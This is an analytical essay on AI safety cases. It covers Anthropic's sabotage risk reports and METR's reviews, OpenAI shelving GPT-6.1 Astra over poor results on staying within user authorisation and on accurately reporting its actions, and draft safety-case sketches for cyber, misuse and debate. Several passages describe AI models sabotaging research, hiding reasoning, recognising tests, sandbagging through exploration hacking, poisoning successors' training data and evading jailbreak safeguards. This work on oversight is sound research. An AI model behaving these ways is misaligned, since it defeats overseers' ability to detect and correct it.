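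These roles conflict when a company is racing to release. Suppose the authors finish the safety case on Friday and the launch is the following Tuesday. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw over the weekend has to take it to executives who control the reviewer's career, and whose main rival may have released a model the week before. The reviewer may also own shares that would lose value if the launch were delayed. It would help if the authors finished earlier, but they would then be describing a model that was still changing. Britain's offshore regulator faced the same conflict between detail and timing. An auditor has more time, but starts after the release.

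The safety case team also depends on colleagues to explain how the company trained the model, and those colleagues are usually busy training the next one.

### Anthropic's pilot report

In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on the safeguards meant to stop Claude Opus 4 from helping users make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its next attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), looked more like a safety case. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues explain in it that the company released the report as practice for duties that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, might later impose. Four people wrote the report and two others at the company reviewed it.

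The report covers sabotage, meaning actions that a model takes on its own, against its developers' intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave three main reasons:

1. The models were unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes.
2. They could not reliably hide their reasoning while doing such tasks.
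3. They were unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

The evidence included capability tests, records of how the models had behaved in use, and trials in which auditors looked for a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Anthropic also examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

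METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the report's conclusion but finds gaps in its argument. The report's first reason is that auditors had caught a flaw, but that flaw was common and easy to trigger, so catching it is weak evidence that they would catch a subtle one. The second reason covers only complex tasks, and METR thinks a model might recognise a test, or keep quiet about a bad motive, without complex reasoning.

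METR also prompted Anthropic to correct a claim about its training. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing them down, which makes its written reasoning poor evidence. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An internal reviewer could have asked the same question, but Anthropic found the problem only after an outside reviewer set out a formal list of assumptions.

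### Did the next report improve?

In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a much more capable model. This time it argued that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals and that its tests had found none. It also argued that the model very probably couldn't hide such goals from the tests, and that the model's limited ability to plan and to reason unseen would make ambitious sabotage very difficult.

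Anthropic admitted that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, which it called concerning. It also said it had no confidence in the results of one test, because it hadn't managed to draw out the model's full ability.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) sorts its objections by severity, as the earlier review did. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the conclusion.

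| | Pilot report, 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the first and last drafts METR reviewed | About two months | Three weeks |
| Significant issues, before and after revision | 6, then 3 | 8, then 6 |
| Minor issues, before and after revision | 17, then 9 | 15, then 9 |
| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed |

Both reports improved under review, but the second did not start out better than the first. The comparison is rough because it is harder to argue that a more capable model is safe, METR's reviewers had had practice by then, and the totals depend on how they divided up their objections. Still, METR again objected that the model might behave well only because it recognised the tests. Anthropic had also dropped the pilot report's condition that no other major AI developer was using Anthropic's models on a large scale.

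The evidence about the model's abilities was weaker too. In its 2025 review, METR had advised Anthropic to develop tests that could show the limits of models able to work for tens or hundreds of hours. Instead, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. Even without pressure, asking only these five to reconsider could only reduce the number who thought the model could replace a researcher.

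METR said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't have that evidence.

### The 2026 risk reports

Anthropic made another survey mistake in its February 2026 Risk Report, counting a missing answer as a no. The report concluded that the risk of a model automating research was very low. METR (2026) went further than before, finding that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion, though it agreed with the conclusion for reasons that had emerged since. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, but still objected that the company had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

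The report was also going out of date, because it covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models but not the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. A commenter on an AI forum, joanv, noticed that Anthropic had begun using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, apparently the day it released the report, and asked whether the report should have mentioned it.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers the new model and rates the risk as very low but higher than for previous models. Three days after publishing it, the company corrected a claim about its monitoring system to say that its testers had attacked one key component, not the whole system. Quick corrections like this help readers, but ideally an internal reviewer would have caught the error before publication.

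Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much more elaborate. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight claims, some with subclaims, and lists limitations. One is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. METR had raised this objection in both earlier reviews, and this time Anthropic raised it itself. This is probably the clearest sign in any of the reports that the writers had learned something from one round to the next.

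They had also become more open about mistakes. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes one case in which AI agents had unrestricted and unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Another mistake was that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to a good deal of pressure from grading, a problem that METR had uncovered a year earlier and that the company had become better at reporting than at preventing.

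METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research with far more access than before, including access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and so doubts whether Anthropic applied that threshold correctly.

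The public can check less of the evidence than it could in 2025. METR found that Anthropic's redactions to the pilot report were small and reasonable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. As the evidence comes to depend more on commercial secrets, readers have to rely more on METR's judgement.

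They also have to trust that METR is free to disagree. Anthropic could veto METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, and it still had a veto over Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. That review says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The terms have since improved for METR, which now has employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve it, but METR says that it did not design that pilot to hold them robustly to account.

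### Are the teams growing?

Some signs are encouraging. Anthropic's policy makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, and a separate team assigned to challenge the company's safety arguments reviewed the sabotage reports. The company also introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before making the model widely available to its own staff as an agent, according to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Twenty-four hours is a short time to find a subtle problem, but the review comes before the decision, so reviewers can still influence it.

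David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that he called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. One resignation doesn't show that a team is shrinking, but whoever leads the writing of these reports learns which teams give straight answers and which tests tend to mislead, and a company can easily lose that knowledge when the person leaves. If the person leaves over a dispute about safety, the company also loses someone who was willing to object.

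### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

About a week before that news, OpenAI had given its critics some reason to think that it acted on its standards. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

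An internal standard binds a company if the company follows it even when it would rather not. OpenAI clearly had reasons to release Astra 6.1. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) points out that news of the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. So the test results apparently stopped a launch that would have made money.

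It was a fairly mild test, though, because the decision set OpenAI back only weeks. The company already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, planned to build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Outsiders also can't tell whether the model failed a standard OpenAI had fixed in advance or whether executives judged the results bad enough after seeing them. The second would still be to their credit, but it would give less assurance about the next model, when the executives or the finances might be different.

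If a new model only has to behave no worse than its predecessor, a company that has released one badly behaved model can also keep releasing equally bad ones. Jackson notes that on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In a safety case, the developer would have to explain why its standard is high enough.

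Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that such decisions should not be left to private companies, since competitors may be less careful. Shelving the release also does not restrict how the company uses a model internally, where OpenAI has repeatedly failed to contain its models.

### Greenblatt's forecast

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought it less than 20% likely that frontier developers would manage to make what he called high-assurance safety cases if a company built, within four years, an AI system that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. These cases would have to show that the risk of an existential catastrophe was very low, perhaps below 0.25% over the company's whole lifetime. He also doubted that any company would hold back on its own because it couldn't make one.

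Greenblatt gave three main reasons. Developers would need to protect their models from theft by the most capable governments, and he thought they were unlikely to manage this in time without severely reducing their productivity. They would also have to show that the model wasn't scheming. Finally, help from earlier AI systems would probably come too late. On fairly optimistic assumptions, he estimated that such help would add the equivalent of six years of safety work, but that five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need high-assurance safety cases themselves.

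Greenblatt's argument about scheming is the most relevant to reviewers. He thought there was only about a 15% chance that all the evidence would turn out well and lower the probability of scheming to 3%. Even then, a developer would still have to cut the risk by a factor of twelve to reach 0.25%, for instance by showing that its controls would stop a scheming model. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction through such controls would be infeasible without an excessive burden, so a model could well be safe without anyone being able to show it.

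One reply is that 0.25% is a very demanding limit. Greenblatt accepts that 5% would be more achievable, but he thinks the security problem would remain and companies would behave much the same. Another reply is that governments could force companies to wait. He thinks this is unlikely if AI advances quickly, though he says clear evidence of a model scheming might change officials' minds. Supporters of a legal requirement can reasonably cite his doubts about voluntary restraint in support of their position.

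Greenblatt concluded that an honest analysis of the risk would often be more useful than a safety case if the company was going to proceed anyway. He was less interested in tests that could reassure people but wouldn't change anyone's behaviour if the results were bad. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction, since its risk reports estimate the remaining risk and describe the company's failures.

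Greenblatt's four years run to the end of 2028, so it is too early to say whether he was right. METR's repeated doubts about models that recognise tests support his view that scheming would be hard to rule out. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's decisions to pause development of some other models, which Jackson also mentions, count slightly against his doubts that companies would be willing to stop. But Greenblatt was talking about pauses of many years, long enough to end a company's chances of staying at the frontier, and no developer has yet had to choose one.

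## Using draft safety cases to find missing evidence

When METR finds a gap in one of Anthropic's reports, the model already exists and there is little time to do the missing research. Researchers can look for gaps earlier by sketching a safety case for a model that nobody has built yet.

### From a top claim to a list of gaps

Researchers start with a top claim, such as that releasing a certain model would not raise the risk of serious cyberattacks to an unacceptable level. They split it into subclaims, and split those again until each is narrow enough to test. Then they ask what evidence would support each of these narrow claims, and whether anyone has it. The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that researchers should go into detail even where they have to guess, because gaps are easier to find in a detailed argument than in a general one. But a draft with many guessed details applies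 to fewer real models.

Ranking the gaps is harder. In most sketches every subclaim has to be true, so removing any one of them leaves the top claim unsupported, and all the gaps look equally important. Researchers therefore also have to ask how doubtful each subclaim is. Suppose an argument needs two independent subclaims, one 99% likely to be true and the other 60%. The chance that both are true is about 59%. Proving the first would raise that chance only to 60%, while proving the second would raise it to 99%.

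### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, drafted an inability argument about cyberattacks. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

- Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - New kinds of attack: the developer will notice them and respond in time.
  - Known kinds of attack: the model cannot help with even the easiest ones. For example, it cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in attacking critical infrastructure.
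    - The model scores below the apprentice's level on exercises in finding and exploiting planted weaknesses.
    - The exercises and the pass mark reflect what people could do in a real attack.
    - The testers brought out the model's full ability.

The pass mark is probably the weakest part of the argument. A reviewer can conclude very little from a score of 30% unless someone knows how well apprentices and technical non-experts do on the same exercises. To find out, researchers would need to run human uplift experiments, in which people attempt the tasks with and without the model. These are expensive, and volunteers don't have a real attacker's motives or constraints. Goemans and colleagues concede that the lack of reliable uplift data makes an inability argument less credible.

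Goemans and colleagues called for better uplift data, a systematic way to rank defeaters, and a way to account for AI that makes attacks more frequent without making attackers more skilled. They also wanted safety cases to assign probabilities to claims instead of treating them as simply true or false, which Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried a few months later on part of a cyber inability argument. Goemans and colleagues thought that knowing when a list of risks is complete may be the hardest problem.

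The template no longer fits GPT-6 Astra, but the missing uplift data still matters for weaker models.

### Putting numbers through a misuse argument

Once a model has a dangerous capability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, sketched such an argument for an imaginary developer. Its model refuses harmful requests, and filters check what goes in and comes out. The developer also verifies users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks (ways of getting round the safeguards) and patches the ones it finds every 24 hours. The argument is roughly this:

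- With its safeguards, the model does not raise expected harm above a set threshold.
  - The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one known route to mass harm.
  - The safeguards keep the risk from that route below the threshold.
    - The developer's tests give a cautious estimate of the risk over the next month.
    - That estimate is below the threshold.
    - The developer fixes any growing problem within a month.
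  - The developer keeps the safeguards in place.

For the tests, the developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and records how long this takes them. It then converts that time into expected harm:

U = aD ∫ [p₂(t) − p₀(t)] f(t) dt

U is the yearly harm that the model adds. The number of attempts a year is a, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long novices keep trying. The chance of success after time t is p₀(t) without AI and p₂(t) with the safeguarded model. (In the paper's own formula for the risk without AI, the success chance is the one for the unprotected model, evidently a slip.)

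The safeguards affect the result only by costing the attacker time:

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

Here p₁ is the chance of success with an unprotected model. With that model, a novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to get answers to r requests. With the safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) days longer.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 50 novices make an attempt each year, and each success kills 1,000 people on average. A novice needs one answer a day, and the red team takes three days to get each answer past the safeguards. A day's progress therefore takes four days, so a novice gets as far in four months as they would in one month with the unprotected model.

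| Novice gives up after | Novices a year | Chance of success without AI | With unprotected model | With safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 4 months | 9 | 0 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 16 months | 1 | 0.1% | 20% | 2% |
| **Expected deaths a year** | | 1 | 420 | 29 |

The model adds 419 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 28 with them. If the threshold is 50, the developer can release it. But suppose one of the inputs is wrong:

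| Corrected input | Expected deaths added a year |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| Getting an answer takes one day, not three | 122 |
| Ten of the 50 novices persist for 16 months, not one | 199 |
| There are 500 attempts a year, not 50 | 280 |
| A success kills 10,000 people, not 1,000 | 280 |

(The second row assumes success chances of 0.02%, 0.5% and 7% after half a month, two months and eight months with the unprotected model. In the third row, the nine extra persistent novices come from the group that gave up after a month.)

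An error of a given size matters most in the red team's result, where a threefold mistake more than quadruples the estimate. But the developer can measure how long evasion takes, both before and after release. The number of attempts and the deaths per success are experts' guesses about events that have hardly ever happened, and either guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If both were ten times too low, the safeguarded model would add 2,800 deaths a year, far above the threshold of 50. Even with just 100 attempts a year instead of 50, the model would add 56 deaths, and the same red team result would no longer justify releasing it.

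On these assumptions, the result depends mostly on the experts' guesses, so the developer would learn more from research on who attempts such attacks than from another round of red teaming. That would not be obvious from a report on the red team's results alone.

Clymer and colleagues call their version a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". At four points in their full argument, including for the numbers that go into the formula, the only evidence they list is "expert assessment". They recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution would be "crying wolf", so they call for tests that are reliable without it. They also leave open what to do about attacks that take only days. In their simulation, the developer had time to respond because the risk took three months to cross the threshold after somebody found a jailbreak that worked on everything. An attack that took days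 would be over before the developer had fixed anything.

### Training by debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, look further ahead, to a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside a company. The worry is that it sabotages the research, for instance by faking results that humans can't check. The developer trains it through debates in which one copy of the model argues for an answer, another challenges the argument, and a simulated human judge decides who gets the reward. The hope is that honesty is the winning strategy. The argument has four main claims:

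1. Training has taught the model to debate about as well as it can.
2. A model that debates this well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. Further training during use keeps that share small.
4. So few errors cannot cause a catastrophe.

The last claim depends on the setting. The model works in an offline datacentre, which the developer resets after each run. If the model takes 1,000 actions in a run and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes about ten errors. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues assume the worst about every error, so the developer would have to show that sabotage takes clearly more than ten bad actions.

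The first claim is the weakest. A model might engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies in training so that the training never reinforces them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want humans to know about. The developer would need evidence that the model isn't holding back, and Buhl, Pfau and colleagues don't know how to get it, which they call "a major gap". Much of the safety case depends on the first claim, because the second applies only to a model that debates well, not to one that has held back.

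One draft safety case is unusually explicit about its missing evidence. Its claim that exploration hacking is the main danger to training rests on what the authors call "mostly a hunch", and the evidence box for that claim is blank. A second claim relies on a new form of debate that was still unpublished. It is meant to handle obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find in a feasible time.

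The research they say is needed includes better rules for debate, experiments to test whether debate works in practice, and ways to detect or prevent exploration hacking. They also want to extend the argument to settings where a single error could be disastrous, and to find out how far honest answers lead to safe actions.

### Whether the sketches created demand for research

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tried to turn gaps in sketches into research projects. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) described its alignment team's plan to sketch a safety case, find the important subproblems and then fund "as many shots on these subproblems as possible". A few weeks later, UK AISI published a research agenda that drew on the debate sketch and whose topics included exploration hacking, obfuscated arguments and systematic errors by human judges.

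The sketch seems to have changed the mind of at least one member of the team, who wrote in reply to a comment on the agenda that the exercise had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the problem than before. The commenter didn't expect debate to work but thought the subproblems would be useful anyway. However, the agenda also concedes that the problems are "not novel to the safety case sketch", which only clarified exactly what researchers had to solve. Researchers had known about obfuscated arguments, for example, since 2020.

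In July 2025 the institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £15 million. That was a substantial sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, spent about $12 million on comparable work the year before. In its call for proposals, UK AISI said many of its alignment questions concerned debate and related methods because its teams and collaborators had focused on those methods, but it also welcomed projects on other problems.

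The link from the sketch to the grants is much harder to trace. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications and total funding of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute first assessed applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. The announcement doesn't mention safety case sketches. Of the three projects it describes, one would build an AI system with separate parts for proposing and checking hypotheses, another applies the economics of incentives to AI, and the third aims to make the outcome of training more predictable. All three could help with gaps in the debate sketch, but so could much alignment research chosen without a sketch in mind.

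The demand may not last either. The institute expected to open another round in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, though other academic grants should follow.

The evidence is weaker for the cyber template. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a grant to Nemesys Insights for a benchmark and a human uplift study, which would provide the kind of data Goemans and colleagues wanted. But AI developers and philanthropists set up the fund in 2023, a year before the template came out, so the match may be a coincidence.

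There are also signs that developers use the format to decide what their tests are for. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind organises its work on misuse around two kinds of safety case, one for models that lack a dangerous capability and one for models whose safeguards have to contain it. But companies were already running such tests and would presumably have continued without the format. On this evidence, sketches have helped one funder describe the research it wants but have probably not created much new demand.

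### Objections from safety engineers and AI researchers

A sketch can also lead researchers to look for the wrong gaps. Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan compare AI safety cases with established practice in other industries and object that AI researchers concentrate on the moment of release. They point out that an aeroplane is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in testing. Researchers who start from the release decision will tend to list missing tests. They may never ask what the developer removed from the training data, or why it chose a design whose reasoning is harder to read.

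Feakins, Habli and Morgan want developers to keep a log of hazards and gather evidence from the start of development until they retire the system. Otherwise, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company has already decided. In their example, they ask for evidence on each hazard from development, deployment and the period afterwards.

They also find a fault in the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues support the claim about new kinds of attack with evidence that the developer has monitoring and an emergency plan, but give no argument that these are enough. Wassyng and colleagues had earlier found much the same fault in industrial safety cases. This gap is particularly damaging in a sketch, because researchers can't investigate a step that nobody has written down. Goemans and colleagues had noticed part of the problem, since they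 list as a defeater the possibility that harm will outpace the monitoring.

The complaint about timing fits the cyber template and the misuse example better than the debate sketch, where the central evidence concerns training.

Researchers who know the method well disagree about its value, according to a small, informal survey based on two email replies and published work. Joshua Clymer, who led the work on the misuse example, expected most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Working on safety cases showed him that a model might misbehave too rarely for tests to catch it but often enough to cause a catastrophe once deployed. Yet he thought that publishing comprehensive safety cases was more work than it was worth, and that policy should focus for now on getting companies to report the risks they observe. An anonymous expert was more enthusiastic and thought developers should be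 required to write safety cases.

Ryan Greenblatt worried that anyone writing a safety case would end up looking for reasons to think the model is safe. His colleague Buck Shlegeris thought that AI safety researchers in general focus too much on futures with enough political will for costly precautions.

Greenblatt's worry applies less to sketches than to a company's safety case, because someone sketching an argument about an imaginary model has nothing to release and loses nothing by leaving an evidence box blank. Clymer's account of what he learned is only one person's report, but the benefit he describes doesn't require a regulator or any other reader.

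### What a legal requirement would add

Staff of the AI Security Institute co-wrote all three sketches, so the work depended on government funding, although no law required anyone to write them. Other governments could get the same benefit by hiring a few researchers, without requiring anything of developers.

Legally requiring safety cases could expose gaps in evidence that a sketch doesn't reveal. A sketch can just list "expert assessment" as evidence, but a developer with a real model has to find the experts and ask them. Anthropic did this when it surveyed employees about Opus 4.6, and METR could then see how weak the resulting evidence was. Developers also hold most of the information needed to fill such gaps, and may not share it voluntarily.

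A company that needs a regulator's approval has a strong reason not to leave any part of its safety case without evidence. It might put in a weak test result instead, which would make the gap harder to find. A requirement only to file the case would create less of this pressure, and the regulator could ask each developer to list its missing evidence alongside its argument. Officials could then compare the lists to see which gaps the whole industry shares, as HSE's offshore reviewers did, and tell research funders about them.

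## How a weak safety case can mislead the people who rely on it

A blank evidence box in a sketch of a safety case does little harm, because readers can see that it is blank. A finished safety case is more dangerous if people rely on it without seeing its gaps. It can then create false assurance, which is confidence in a system's safety that the evidence does not justify. A safety case that changes nobody's mind only wastes the company's work in writing it, but one that creates false assurance may lead people to make worse decisions than they would have made without it.

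Suppose, to take an invented example, that a board thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and will release it only if the chance is below 5%. Without a safety case, it holds the model back. Its staff then write a favourable one. The board assumes that they could have done this for 90% of safe models but only 10% of dangerous ones, so it revises its estimate:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

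It therefore releases the model. But suppose the methods are so immature that the staff could also have written a favourable safety case for 80% of dangerous models. The chance of danger is then

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 9%

and the board should still have held the model back. The safety case told it almost nothing. The harm came from the board's mistaken belief that a dangerous model would rarely get a favourable one.

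### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, finished refuelling in mid-air on a mission over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew had a fire warning. They could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier crew saw the Nimrod explode (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). All 14 people on board died.

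Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The danger had existed for years, since the manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

The Ministry of Defence had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the ministry's project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from the Review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

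The result contained basic errors of fact, several of which appear in the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*:

| Claim in the safety case | Actual state of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area where the fire later started | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
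| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

Crews and maintenance staff could have corrected much of this. But very few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, knew the safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

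The Review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the errors went uncorrected. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the duct was among them. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The project team failed to read the reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

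Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. He blamed all three organisations and criticised ten individuals, including two former heads of defence logistics who had overseen years of cuts and reorganisation. According to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and set up an independent regulator for military aviation. He wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but write shorter ones in-house, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also wanted them renamed "Risk Cases" to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety.

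This happened in a mature industry, to an aircraft that its maker and operator had known for decades. Other industries had already had similar problems. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard about safety cases that consultants wrote to satisfy the rules, and about auditors who checked the paperwork but not what happened in practice. AI companies therefore can't count on experience alone to correct these faults.

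The requirement was new, however, so this was also a first attempt. More practice might have helped the ministry with the technical analysis, as an advocate of early safety cases could argue, but reading a report before signing it off does not take years of practice.

It is harder to show that the safety case was worse than having none. Nimrods had flown for 30 years without one and would presumably have kept flying, and people already believed they were safe before the document was written. The loss is therefore clear evidence of a missed opportunity but weaker evidence that the document made anyone less careful. The best evidence that it did is probably the false claim about fire suppression, which gave readers who believed it less reason to worry about a fire. Haddon-Cave also thought that a duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call". The ministry might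 have reacted more strongly to it without a safety case in progress, but nobody can know that now.

### How authors and reviewers go wrong

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. She advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people wanted the United States to adopt safety cases, and argued against this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Greenblatt has a similar worry about people who write safety cases. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) cites research that describes avoiding this bias as "extremely difficult, or even impossible".

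Employers and customers can make the bias worse. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted. An AI developer's staff would also know which answer their executives wanted.

Leveson thinks reviewers have the same bias as authors. In *NYTimes* (Leveson, 2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, she describes a European regulator who accepted companies' risk calculations because their systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. She asked how the staff could know whether the calculations were reasonable, and he had no answer. A reviewer in that position can check whether an argument is coherent, but has to take the author's word for what the system is like and which hazards matter.

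Other engineers doubted that reviewers were so easily misled. In the same *NYTimes* thread (2014), Peter Bernard Ladkin asked why the people who assess designs in civil aerospace don't suffer badly from confirmation bias, if it is such a big problem. A reply to Leveson in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* notes that some companies present the same case for the same equipment both to assessors who use safety cases and to civil aviation assessors who don't. Its writer had seen no systematic difference in how the two groups worked. That experience is useful, but a colleague might not notice a bias that most assessors shared. The Nimrod case doesn't settle the matter, because QinetiQ hadn't read the reports and so could hardly have absorbed their reasoning.

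Safety cases can also take time away from making the system safer. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish activities meant to manage safety from the prevention of injury. They argue that prevention is so hard to measure that evidence of having done the activities takes its place. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) studied safety professionals at work and found that they concentrated on administrative and social tasks and often could not say what a task was for. An AI company's safety staff could similarly spend a month answering a regulator's comments instead of testing whether a monitor works.

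Rae and Provan think safety work can be useful even when it prevents no injuries, because organisations need it to convince others that they are doing enough and could not carry on their business otherwise. This need makes false assurance more likely, because a document can convince people whether or not the system is safe. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that give unwarranted assurance. They find it in everyday safety work as well as in past accidents, so the absence of a disaster doesn't show that a company has avoided it.

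### Whether safety cases work

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) warn that the field may face a crisis of legitimacy. Although they work on safety cases themselves, they found little serious research into whether money spent on safety cases would do more good if spent on other safety activities. The main review of the subject relied on published work and interviews, and they regard reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Researchers lack controlled studies partly because companies keep their safety cases private and won't pay to assure the same system twice.

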